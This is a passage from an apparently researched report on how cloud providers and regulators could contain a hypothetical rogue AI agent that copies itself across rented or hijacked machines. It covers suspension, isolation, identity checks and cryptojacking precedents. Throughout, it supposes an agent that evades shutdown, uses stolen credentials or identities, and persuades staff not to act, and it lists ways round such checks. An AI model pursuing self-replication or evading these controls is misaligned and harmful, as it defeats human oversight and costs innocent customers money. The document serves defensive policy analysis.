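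Customers can set similar limits in advance. A consultant quoted by InfoQ recommends rules that block expensive types of machine throughout an account. If the studio had done this, no one could have used the stolen key to start machines with AI chips.

Next, the provider can cut the twelve machines off from the network. This disables an agent that relies on a hosted model. An agent with its own weights can keep running, but it cannot copy itself, attack anyone or receive instructions. A miner can keep calculating but cannot send results to its pool.

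A complete block works better than a list of forbidden addresses, because a program that can't reach one address can often try another. It is also easy to reverse. But the provider has to apply it only to the right machines, because blocking the whole account's traffic would also take the shop offline.

### Stopping or isolating the machines

A provider can isolate, stop or delete any machine it hosts. Isolating a machine leaves it running without a network connection or usable credentials. Stopping it usually leaves its disk intact, while deleting it may remove the disk as well. Confidential computing, which hides the machine's memory, does not prevent any of these actions.

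Stopping a machine erases its memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the agent was doing, such as the keys it has collected or the addresses of other copies. Isolating the machine keeps this evidence and prevents it from starting another copy, so an isolated copy counts as removed in the earlier calculation of survival times. The studio would still be paying for the isolated machine, so the provider would presumably want to waive the charge.

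The provider has to remove the scheduled job before the machines, or the job will replace each machine the provider removes. Many honest customers also set up their websites to start a new server automatically when an old one fails, so the provider cannot assume that every replacement is malicious.

A break-in to an existing machine is harder to deal with. If a copy of the agent had got into the studio's web server, isolating that server would take the shop offline. The studio could rebuild the server from a backup, but unless it knew when the agent got in, the backup might contain the agent too.

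### When the provider may suspend an account

Suspending an account stops everything in it at once, including any workloads the provider hasn't found. When Google Cloud suspends a project, its workloads shut down and their owner loses access to them, according to the company's *Project suspension guidelines*. The owner receives an email explaining how to appeal. Suspending a billing account stops every project that the account pays for.

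Providers' contracts give them broad authority to do this. The AWS Customer Agreement, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Immediate Account Suspension Authority*, lets AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else. That would cover the studio's account, even though the studio's only fault was losing a key.

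Google usually expects the customer to fix a violation first, and says it may suspend the project if the customer doesn't. This is reasonable for an honest customer who reads email promptly. But if the studio took two days to answer, an agent that copies itself every five hours could complete nine rounds of copying. A provider that warns first should at least freeze the quotas and isolate the machines while it waits for a reply.

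### Hijacked customers and rogue operators

If the agent had opened the account itself, suspension would be the obvious choice. Milder measures would achieve little, because the account's owner can often undo them. Unit 42's researchers lifted the AWS quarantine on their own accounts, and an agent with full control of its account could presumably do the same. Suspending the agent's account would harm no honest customer, and the provider would lose only the revenue from it.

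In the studio's case, suspension closes its shop and may lock out the people best placed to clean up. Google Cloud tells customers with compromised credentials to revoke them and delete any unauthorised machines. But in 2026 a suspended customer reported in *GCP project suspended for resource hijacking* that they could not reach the pages needed to identify or delete the stolen key, and had heard nothing since appealing more than a week earlier.

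fernandoredondo (2026), in *Suspended Google Cloud Project*, described a similar problem. Google had suspended the project on suspicion of hijacking, and about 1,200 paying users of a study app could not log in before their exams. Nine days after appealing, the customer was still waiting. Google says it answers most appeals within two business days. Two forum posts cannot show how common long delays are, and people whose appeals go smoothly have little reason to post. They do show how bad a suspension can be for a small business when the appeal stalls.

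Google asks on its appeal form whether the project was compromised and whether the behaviour was intentional. The studio would say that it was compromised and that the behaviour was not intentional. A rogue operator would give the same answers, so the reviewer needs other evidence, such as how long the account existed before the trouble started and whether it had ordinary customers. A three-year-old shop with real sales is probably not a front for an AI agent, but a week-old account is much harder to judge.

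In the earlier false-alarm example, suspending every flagged account would cut off about 105 innocent customers for each rogue workload it stopped. That might be worthwhile for a dangerous enough workload, but clearly not for a cryptocurrency miner. Freezing quotas on the same accounts would do far less damage, so a provider can justify it on weaker evidence.

Customers can make the provider's choice easier by keeping their workloads in separate accounts. InfoQ recommends giving each AI agent its own account within the customer's organisation. The provider or the customer could then shut down that account without affecting the shop. This helps only if the agent's credentials don't also work elsewhere, and it would not have protected a studio that kept everything in one account.

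### The Railway suspension

Providers can mistakenly suspend large customers too. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's automated systems suspended Railway, which had more than three million users and said it spent about $2 million a month with Google. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had detected a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. Railway denies receiving any advance notice.

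*Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives Railway's timeline. Google reversed the suspension and restored access at 22:29 UTC, 19 minutes after Railway's first alarm. By then, Railway's machines on Google Cloud had stopped and it could not reach their disks. The disks were all ready by 23:54, but machines did not begin to recover until 01:30. The outage lasted about eight hours, most of which went to restarting everything in the right order.

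The damage also spread beyond Google. Railway ran other customers' applications on AWS and on its own hardware, and these kept running, but the system that gave Railway's network their locations was on Google Cloud. Once the network's stored locations expired, visitors could no longer reach the applications. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) points out that spreading machines across several regions offers no protection when the provider suspends the whole account.

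Railway's outage also indicates how suspending an account could affect a rogue workload spread over several providers. Copies elsewhere would keep running, but they might lose contact with one another if they all depended on something in the suspended account. Without such a shared dependency, the workload would lose only the copies in that account.

A strong argument for automated suspension is that it is fast enough to keep up with a spreading program. Railway's case suggests that it needs an exception for accounts that many other people depend on. A human reviewer could have spent ten minutes looking at a customer of that size before suspending it, while the provider isolated the machines that looked suspicious.

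### Microsoft's decision to cut off a military unit

At the opposite extreme, Microsoft took seven weeks to cut off a unit of the Israeli military in 2025. The customer was authorized to use the services and controlled them, so this was not a rogue workload. The case is still useful because Microsoft explained who made the decision and what evidence it used.

On 6 August, The Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's standard terms prohibited this kind of use. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an outside consultancy. On 25 September, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

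In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith said Microsoft had not read the customer's content. Reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith also acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments.

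The review allowed Microsoft to disable particular services while continuing its cybersecurity work for Israel, but it also gave the unit plenty of time to move its data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes reporting that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to AWS.

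A provider could not take seven weeks to deal with the studio's twelve machines, but it could isolate them right away and leave the harder decisions for later. Isolation needs only a reasonable suspicion and is easy to undo. Closing the customer's account for good, or accusing someone of misconduct, deserves a proper review.

### Deleting disks and images

The image in the studio's account can start more copies of the agent as soon as someone lifts the suspension. To prevent that, the provider or the studio has to delete the image and the disks of the twelve machines. Investigators would first want the evidence copied to storage that cannot run anything.

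Google's normal process leaves plenty of time for this. Google marks a project for deletion only after nine months of suspension, and full deletion takes about another 30 days, though some stored files disappear much sooner. AWS's quarantine policy also prevents the holder of a leaked key from deleting stored files, which protects the victim's data and the evidence.

Quick deletion is dangerous, as Google Cloud showed in May 2024 when it accidentally deleted a large part of the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), a Google employee had left a field blank when setting up one of UniSuper's private clouds. The software defaulted to a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning, because Google's systems sent warnings only when a customer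 had asked for the deletion.

UniSuper lost access on 2 May and did not fully recover until 15 May, according to TechSpot. It recovered because its backups in Google's separate storage service survived and because it also used another company's backup software. Google says it has fixed the fault, and that it protects customers from accidental deletion with advance notice, human checks and a period in which they can undo a deletion. Even a provider in a hurry to remove a rogue workload has little reason to skip those safeguards, because a disk in a suspended account cannot run anything.

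Backups can also restore a rogue workload. In the studio's case, another customer's account still holds a copy of the agent's image. The EleKtra-Leak thief likewise started machines from private images. Cleaning one victim's account would not necessarily have removed those images, but AWS could use their IDs to search for them in other accounts. The same kind of search could lead the provider from the studio to the second customer.

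The provider could not find an image that the agent had copied to another provider or rebuilt under a new number. If the agent uses an open-weight model, it may not need the image, because it can download the weights again. Deleting the image would force the agent to repeat some preparation and would destroy any information stored only there.

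## Can identity checks keep a rogue agent from renting machines?

A provider that closes a rogue agent's account gains little if the agent can open another one the same day. Signing up for an ordinary cloud account usually takes an email address, a payment card and a phone number that can receive a code. These checks show that someone can pay and that someone has the phone, but they don't establish who the customer is. Cryptocurrency miners have already automated sign-up for free accounts.

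Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to find out who a client really is, and the US government has been considering similar rules for cloud companies since 2021. Such checks could make it harder for a rogue agent to rent a machine. But most of the proposals target Chinese companies or very large training runs, and an agent trying to rent one or two machines fits neither category.

### What KYC would add to the sign-up form

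In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) worked out how banks' know-your-customer duties might apply to companies that rent out computing power. If an agent applied for four AI chips in the name of Larkfield Analytics, a company it had made up, the provider would go through five steps.

1. The provider asks for the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and directors, and for a short account of what the machines are for. The agent can invent all of this in seconds.
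2. The provider checks the answers against government registries. Larkfield Analytics isn't in any of them, so the application fails. To get further, the agent needs a real company's details or someone to register a company for it.
3. The provider finds out who ultimately owns or controls the company, including anyone with at least a 25% stake. It records each owner's date of birth, home address and government ID number. An agent has none of these, so it needs a human's.
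4. Once the machines are running, the provider watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. A company that said it would analyse sales figures but keeps ordering more AI chips would get a second look.
5. The provider reports customers who match a government list of warning signs, such as money from an unclear source, and refuses anyone the rules exclude.

Cloud providers already collect much of the information needed to identify a customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that this typically includes names, phone numbers, card and bank details, internet addresses and government ID, but warns that customers can fake much of it. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would therefore mainly add a check that these details are real and, above all, a search for a human owner.

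For customers who work hard to hide their identity, Heim and colleagues suggest a stricter procedure that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer and its owners. A provider could justify that for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, but not for a $10 server.

### How far the US rules got

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 out of concern that foreign hackers were using rented American machines. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers.

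The department took three years to publish a draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). In the meantime, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, in October 2023. According to National Law Review, the draft was written to carry out both orders, so one part covered identity and another covered training AI models.

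According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the identity part would have required US providers to run a customer identification programme and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Commerce could also have prohibited dealings with a particular foreign person or country.

This part would have covered small machines because, as Heim and colleagues note, it applied to all foreign customers, however little they rented. A student in Brazil renting a $5 server, for example, would have had to prove who she was. Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a definition of provider broad enough to include anyone who offers processing or storage on which customers can run their own software.

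The Department of Commerce's rule on identity checks would not apply to an American student in Ohio, because the emergency powers behind it cover only foreign persons. A rogue agent would therefore have had a good reason to pose as an American. The rule covers accounts in which foreign persons have an interest, and it is unclear how that would apply to an agent that nobody controls.

The training part would have required providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large AI models. Biden's order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or single calculations such as multiplications. This part would not have affected a rogue agent that was only running a finished model.

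The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on the draft until 29 April 2024. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes Biden's order as "now-repealed", so the training reports have lost their legal basis. The identity checks rested on Trump's separate 2021 order, but they appear never to have become binding either. In December 2026 Microsoft was still asking the government to make cloud companies screen their customers.

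Egan and Heim describe a July 2023 bill in Congress that would have prohibited support for remote use of export-controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. It did not become law. They opposed a blanket ban, partly because Chinese customers would turn to other suppliers. They also preferred renting chips to exporting them, because a provider can shut off access to a rented chip "at any stage" (*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*).

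### Microsoft's call for mandatory screening

Microsoft has wanted know-your-customer (KYC) rules since at least 2023. In testimony to a Senate committee that year, its president, Smith (2023), proposed requiring AI developers to "know their customer, their cloud, and their content". *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he renewed the call on 8 December 2026 as part of a larger plan, which would also let officials halt the release of dangerous models by mid-2027. Goldman (2026), in *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'*, described it as the most urgent plea yet from a large technology company to rein in AI.

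The checks would apply to customers who want frontier-scale computing power or high-risk model capabilities, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*. They would also cover intermediaries such as resellers and continue after the customer got access. The checks are partly meant to limit China's access to advanced AI, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

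The plan may not be adopted. KBY Technologies cites reporting that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and that a bipartisan bill would probably face a veto.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Main target | Would it cover a small rented machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Told Commerce to write rules | Foreign hackers | Only through a final rule |
| Draft rule, identity checks (2024) | Apparently never binding | Foreign customers of any size | Yes, if the customer is foreign |
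| Draft rule, training reports (2024) | Underlying order repealed | Foreign customers training large models | No |
| Remote-access bill (2023) | Not law | Users in China and Macau | Yes, if it has a controlled chip and the user is in China or Macau |
| Microsoft's proposal (2026) | Request to Congress | Frontier-scale computing, high-risk model capabilities | Probably not |

The draft's identity checks would have done the most to hinder a rogue agent, although they were meant for hackers. Microsoft's newer proposal would do less, unless "high-risk model capabilities" came to include the hosted models that light agents use.

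### Why a training threshold misses the agent

Egan and Heim wanted KYC to apply only above a threshold of computing power, measured in total operations. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A provider can work out each customer's total from its billing records, which show which chips the customer rented and for how long. It would issue warnings as a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off access at 100% if the customer hadn't passed the checks.

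This makes good sense for training runs, because developers need thousands of chips wired closely together and usually have to negotiate with a sales team to get them. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it, so the scheme would bother very few people.

Heim and colleagues kept the focus on large workloads but gave providers more to do. Besides securing AI systems and keeping records, providers would verify what their customers were doing and enforce the rules. They could check that a customer had told the government about a large training run, for example, and withhold the machines until it had. Heim and colleagues also recommended extending the checks to American developers, which would need new legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also includes KYC among the tools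 for a worldwide pause on training above a threshold.

A rogue agent might, for example, spread to 200 copies, with two in each of 100 accounts across ten providers. Each copy would run on two H100 chips, like the largest model in the copying tests by Air and colleagues. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format that AI models commonly use.

- One account: 4 chips × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second
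- Time for one account to reach 10²⁶ operations: about 790 years
- All 100 accounts: 400 chips × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- Time for all of them together to reach 10²⁶ operations: about 8 years

A related trick in banking is called structuring. US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, which Congress made a crime. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the same thing and proposed that providers compare records to find customers buying from several companies at once. In this example, comparing records would not be enough, because even if all ten providers added up the agent's use perfectly, it would take eight years to trigger an alarm.

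Money would limit the agent much sooner. At $5 to $8 an hour each, the 200 copies would cost $24,000 to $38,400 a day. An investigator who traces the source of that money is more likely to find the agent than one who counts computing operations.

Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. To catch one of these accounts within a month, a regulator would have to set the threshold at about 10²² operations, a ten-thousandth of the figure in Biden's order. That would cover every customer who spends roughly $7,000 to $11,500 a month on AI chips, and the agent could still fall below the threshold by running one copy in each account. An agent that calls a hosted model needs no AI chips of its own, so almost no threshold of this kind would catch it.

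In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a rogue model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, and they say providers should make sure that customers are legitimate legal entities. Their main scheme wouldn't check this for small customers. But they also suggest combining it with Trump's 2021 order, so that every customer would go through a light check and the largest would go through a thorough one. The light check matters more for stopping a rogue agent because it would cover small customers.

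### Ways around a check on every account

If every provider checked every new customer, with no threshold, the agent in the example would need identities for its 100 accounts. Ten would be enough if each provider allowed one account per identity, because the agent could use each identity at all ten providers. But when one provider caught an account, it could give the name to the other nine, and they could close the accounts that shared it. Today they would have little to search for beyond a card number or a phone number, which the agent could vary between accounts.

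The obvious way for a rogue agent to pass an identity check is to use a stolen identity. A registry can confirm that a person exists, but not that the applicant is that person. Providers can ask for a live photograph to compare with an ID document, which makes a stolen identity harder to use. Agents struggled with identity checks in RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI would need to copy itself, though we can infer little about newer models from that result.

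Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, are a problem even for banks. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to report their real owners from January 2024 would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. They also suggested that investigators could spot-check customers, since only a few would exceed their threshold, but nobody could do that for millions of small accounts.

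A willing human helper is even harder to stop. Some people might rent machines for an agent because it pays them, or because they think it deserves to keep running. The helper has a real name, a real card and a clean record, so the provider has nothing false to find. With KYC records, investigators would still have someone to question, and people may be less willing to help if they know the provider has their name on file.

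When a customer rents a machine through a reseller, the provider may have verified the reseller thoroughly but know nothing about the customer. To address this, the US draft rule would make American providers responsible for their foreign resellers. The provider would have to trust the reseller's checks or repeat them.

The agent could also rent from a foreign provider that US rules don't cover. A copy needs only a machine or two, so a single company with lax checks might be enough to keep the agent running. Some neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialise in AI chips, have weak security in other respects.

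An agent that hijacks an existing account avoids the identity check. The design studio, for example, is a genuine business and would have passed KYC years before the agent found its key. An agent that breaks into a running machine doesn't go through sign-up either. KYC therefore defends against only one of the three routes to a machine, which is renting it.

A second identity check could still help the studio. The provider could hold the sudden order for AI chips until the owner repeated the live photograph, which an intruder with only a stolen key could not do. This would annoy some honest customers, but they would have to do it only once, and their existing machines could keep running in the meantime.

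### What an imperfect check could still do

A check that agents sometimes get past can still stop an outbreak if it slows them down enough. In the earlier example, copies survive for ten hours. If each new copy needed its own account, and getting one approved raised the average time between copies from five hours to twelve, each copy would leave only 10 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.83 successors instead of two, and the population would shrink.

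Identity checks work only if an approved account can't run many copies of the agent. Otherwise the agent passes the check once and then multiplies as before. A provider would get much more out of identity checks by combining them with low quotas for new accounts, so that each identity can rent only a few machines at first.

Identity records also help after a shutdown. A provider that has suspended an account could refuse the same person the next day, even if they used a new email address and card. But if the identity was stolen, the victim may be unable to open their own account, so the provider would need a better appeal process than the ones some suspended customers have described.

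### Privacy, cost and displacement

The US draft rule drew objections well before anyone applied it to rogue agents. Lawfare said the rule could raise concerns about privacy, other countries' dependence on American technology firms and the reach of US law beyond its borders. In support of the privacy concern, Heim and colleagues note that European judges have twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. They also note that in 2022 the US government used foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

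Heim and colleagues reply that oversight of frontier AI would involve few companies, and that privacy law protects companies' data less strictly than individuals' data. Providers would rely on billing and technical records and would not read customers' files. For customers in allied countries, providers could report to the customer's own government instead of the U.S. government.

These are good replies for a scheme limited to frontier AI, but not for one that would catch a rogue agent. That scheme would have to check people who rent very small machines, many of them private individuals. Some, such as dissidents running websites, have good reasons to stay anonymous. A provider could reduce the harm by using an outside identity service that confirms the applicant is a real person without passing on their documents. But someone would still hold a list connecting names to accounts, which governments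 and thieves would want.

According to Egan and Heim, financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They expected a cloud scheme to cost far less because it would affect only a few customers and some of the richest providers, but that advantage would be lost if every account had to be checked.

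An automated check of an ID document is much cheaper than a bank's full investigation, so the total cost would probably stay well below what banks spend. Mistakes may be a bigger problem than the expense. If a check wrongly rejected 1% of a million honest applicants, 10,000 people would be unable to rent a machine or would need a human to review their case.

Identity checks would be harder for small providers than for large ones. Endicott (2026) argued in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* that Microsoft's plan looks like an attempt to keep smaller rivals from catching up. According to KBY Technologies, Microsoft's answer is that larger providers should share their screening tools with smaller ones and that the rules should not burden smaller companies. Sharing tools would help, but exempting small providers would undermine the checks, because a rogue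 agent could rent from them instead.

Displacement is the risk that customers, and eventually providers, move to countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim accept that this would weaken a purely American scheme over time. They point out that US companies own most of the large data centres, and argue that the US government could persuade other countries to adopt similar rules or, as a last resort, withhold chips from those that refuse. This might work fairly well against a company that needs thousands of the best chips in one place. But a rogue agent needs so few that it could probably still find somewhere to rent them, even under a very successful international agreement.

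The broad version may also not work at all. Heim and colleagues cite a US government advisory committee's criticism that checking every foreign customer would be ineffective against cyber threats. Determined hackers can steal an account or an identity, and a capable agent presumably could too. The broad check seems most useful against agents that are less capable or short of money, so whether it justifies asking millions of people for identity documents depends on how common such agents become. If there are very few, low quotas and a second check for unusual orders would provide much of the benefit with far less intrusion.

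### Registering the agents themselves

KYC identifies the customer, but a customer may run dozens of agents alongside ordinary software. Other proposals would give each agent its own identity. KBY Technologies reports that under Microsoft's December 2026 plan, every agent should have a separate identity and explicit permissions, with monitoring and enforcement from outside the agent.

Suppose Alice's agent used her credential to copy itself to a DigitalOcean server. If the agent had had its own credential, DigitalOcean would have known that a program was asking for the server, and Alice could have barred the agent from creating servers without her approval. She could also have revoked the agent's credential without losing access to her own account.

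*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a legal registry that ties each agent to at least one identified person or company, and to machine-readable terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. The paper argues that current technical systems can show that an agent had permission to do something, but not who is legally responsible for the action. Its definition of an agent includes any copy the agent makes of itself, so each copy would also need a responsible owner.

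The scheme also lets the owner or the registry revoke an agent, which the paper calls a "legal kill switch", and it recommends that organisations admit only registered agents. A cloud provider that followed this advice would refuse to rent machines to any agent without a valid entry. After a revocation, every participating provider could stop dealing with the agent without first finding each of its accounts. Copies already running would continue until someone stopped the machines.

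Finance has similar proposals, known as "Know Your Agent". *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes registries and digital wallets that would record who authorised an agent and what it may spend. Gong also explains why agents are likely to try new kinds of payment in cryptocurrency first. A program can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet without the customer checks that a bank must make before opening an account. A cloud provider that accepted payment from these wallets would lose even the weak evidence that a payment card provides, unless it also required a registered identity.

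A rogue agent has good reason not to register, and Blycha and colleagues warn about unregistered agents that can copy themselves. Registration could still expose such an agent if nearly all legitimate agents had registered, because a missing entry would then be suspicious. But a provider often can't tell that a program is an agent. As long as people can rent machines without proving that they are people, an unregistered agent can rent them by posing as a person.

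## What does the record of cryptojacking show?

Cryptojacking, the use of someone else's computers to mine cryptocurrency, is the closest long-running precedent for a rogue AI agent in the cloud. Automated programs take over machines, push out rival programs and often return after being removed by the provider. Cloud companies have dealt with this since at least 2019. Miners have used all three routes to a machine: breaking in, opening accounts and stealing credentials.

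### TeamTNT: breaking into machines

Researchers first spotted the TeamTNT group's mining worm in May 2020, according to Help Net Security's *Updated cryptojacking worm steals AWS credentials*. The worm scanned the internet for servers whose owners had left Docker, a tool for packaging and running programs, open to commands from anyone. On each one it started a miner and deleted any rival miners. The worm used machines that customers were already running, so the provider's records would have shown no new machines being launched.

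By August 2020 the worm was also copying AWS credentials from infected machines. Cado Security's *Team TNT* called it the first worm the company had seen do this. One mining pool listed 119 infected systems, and the two cryptocurrency wallets that Cado linked to the attacks had received about $300. That is only a few dollars per machine, though the group also ran other campaigns.

Cado sent TeamTNT decoy AWS credentials. Nobody had used them by the time Cado published, so the group was either checking stolen keys by hand or hadn't got its automation working. Later, Unit 42 found the group using stolen keys to map what each AWS account contained. It was also collecting credentials for 16 more applications, including Google Cloud. One badly configured server could now give the group access to a customer's whole account.

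No provider or police force is known to have shut TeamTNT down. The group announced in November 2021 that it was quitting, but within a year security companies were again finding attacks that resembled its work, which may have come from the same people or from imitators. Cado notes that people who write mining worms copy each other's code, and TeamTNT itself had copied a rival worm's code for turning off Alibaba Cloud's security tools. A provider may therefore have to deal with a worm long after its creators have stopped working on it.

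### Automated Libra: opening accounts in bulk

Automated Libra, a group based in South Africa, opened free and trial accounts, mined until the allowance ran out and left any bills unpaid. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, which uses the campaign's other name, traced the activity back to August 2019. Unit 42 counted more than 130,000 accounts, about 100,000 of them at Heroku, a company that runs customers' applications.

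At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five accounts a minute on GitHub, which lets programmers run small jobs on its machines. GitHub's sign-up page had a picture puzzle meant to block automated programs, but the group's software could solve it.

One of the largest unpaid bills that Unit 42 found was $190, which is hardly worth investigating. The total cost to providers was much larger. The forum post *Purpleurchin Cryptocurrency Miners Scouring free GitHub, Heroku accounts* quotes an estimate by the security company Sysdig that mining one unit of the cryptocurrency Monero this way would cost a provider more than $100,000. One Monero was then worth $146, so providers would lose nearly $700 for every dollar the group made. The group could mine this inefficiently because it wasn't paying for the machines.

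Fast removal also works less well against this kind of operation than against a worm. If copies start other copies, removing them quickly enough makes the whole population die out. Automated Libra's mining accounts didn't open new accounts. Separate programs did that at a steady rate, so the number of accounts open at any time was roughly that rate multiplied by how long each account lasted. At four new accounts a minute, the numbers would be:

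- If each account lasts a day: 4 × 1,440 = 5,760 accounts
- If each lasts an hour: 4 × 60 = 240 accounts
- If each lasts ten minutes: 4 × 10 = 40 accounts

Faster removal shrinks the operation but does not end it. Ending it requires stopping the programs that open the accounts or making accounts harder to get. Unit 42 found some of the programs running at Togglebox, another hosting company. Togglebox could have disrupted the operation more by stopping them than GitHub could by closing accounts one at a time.

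Heroku made accounts harder to get by ending its free plans in November 2022, citing the effort its staff spent on fraud and abuse. This also shut out students and hobbyists who had not abused the plans. Automated Libra could still use other providers, and in January 2023 Unit 42 still described the group as constantly improving its operation.

### The 2025 campaign on Amazon: stealing credentials

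AWS traced another mining campaign to 2 November 2025, after its engineers saw similar techniques in many customers' accounts. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, the intruder used stolen credentials that gave nearly full control of those accounts. Miners were running within ten minutes of the first access.

The intruder set up 14 groups of machines, each with a target of 20 and a maximum of 999, which would total 280 machines at first and nearly 14,000 at most. Few customers have quotas near that high, so in practice the quota limited the theft. The intruder checked the quotas before starting and later ordered individual machines to use up whatever remained. A customer with a low quota would have lost less money even if nobody was monitoring the account.

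Groups like these automatically replace machines that disappear, much like the scheduled job in the design studio example. The intruder also turned on a setting meant to prevent accidental deletion, so owners had to turn it off before they could delete the machines. A person can turn it off in a moment, but AWS warns that the setting can disrupt automated clean-up. If the clean-up fails, the miners keep running until someone notices.

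AWS alerted the affected customers and advised them on how to respond. It said the activity fell on the customer's side of its division of responsibility, because the intruder had used valid credentials rather than a flaw in AWS itself. AWS had the power to stop the machines, but customers had to do much of the clean-up themselves.

AWS did not say how many accounts the campaign affected. The intruder's mining package was uploaded to Docker Hub, a public library of such packages, four days before the campaign began, and had more than 100,000 downloads before Docker Hub removed it. One victim's machines could have downloaded it many times, so the download count is a poor guide to the number of victims.

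AWS called the campaign ongoing, while TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* reported that it had since been dealt with. The article added that similar attacks could easily reappear, and AWS warned that the intruders might upload similar packages under other names.

### How quickly mining starts, and how common it is

The best-known figures come from Google Cloud's Threat Horizons reports. In 58% of the cases covered by the first report, published in November 2021, mining software was on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in, according to SC Magazine. Google concluded that it was nearly impossible for a person to step in that quickly. The figure is now five years old, but the 2025 Amazon campaign suggests that automated intruders are still very fast.

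A delay of a few minutes is usually tolerable with mining, because the cost builds up over hours. It would matter more with an AI agent that only needs to copy a few text files to another machine, because it might do so before a person had read the alert.

The share of cloud break-ins that involve mining seems to have fallen since 2021, although Google has not counted the same thing each time.

| Period | What Google counted | Share involving mining |
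|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 compromised Google Cloud machines | 86% |
| Second half of 2023 | Intrusions | 65% |
| First half of 2024 | Intrusions | Nearly 59% |
| Second half of 2025 | Cases handled by Google's Mandiant security teams, on any major cloud | At most 9% |

The 2021 figure comes from Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021), and the next two come from Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024). In *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #11 Is Out!*, Chuvakin, who works on security at Google Cloud, quoted figures for the second half of 2024 about intruders moving through their victims' systems but none about mining, and joked, "not sure what happened to cryptomining, I think we fixed it".

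The 2025 limit is an inference from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026). Data theft, fraud and ransomware made up 91% of Mandiant's cases, which leaves at most 9% for mining. These cases probably understate mining, because a company that has lost its customers' records is much more likely to call in investigators than one with an unexpected $200 bill. Mining has probably become a smaller part of the problem, but it continues, and the same report describes miners exploiting a software flaw within about 48 hours of its disclosure.

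### Charles Parks and $3.5 million of unpaid computing

Charles Parks, a self-styled cryptocurrency influencer from Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing, or roughly $14,000 a day, from two cloud providers between January and August 2021. He used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York).

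The providers were a Seattle company that lost $2.5 million and a Redmond company that lost more than $969,000. DCD, a data centre publication, concluded that they were probably Amazon and Microsoft.

Parks registered accounts under various names and companies and persuaded the providers to raise his limits and let him pay later. He told one of them that he was building an online training company for 10,000 simultaneous students. Staff noticed odd usage and unpaid bills and asked him about them, but he talked them out of acting. An AI agent that writes convincing emails might be able to do the same.

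Suspending his accounts didn't stop him either. Prosecutors said he had five accounts at one provider and twice began using a new one within a day of a suspension for non-payment and fraud (Reddick, *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*). Some of his email addresses used the domains of companies he ran, so checking who owned those companies might have connected the accounts. This is one of the better arguments for know-your-customer rules, although the checks would have to cover new accounts before they became large.

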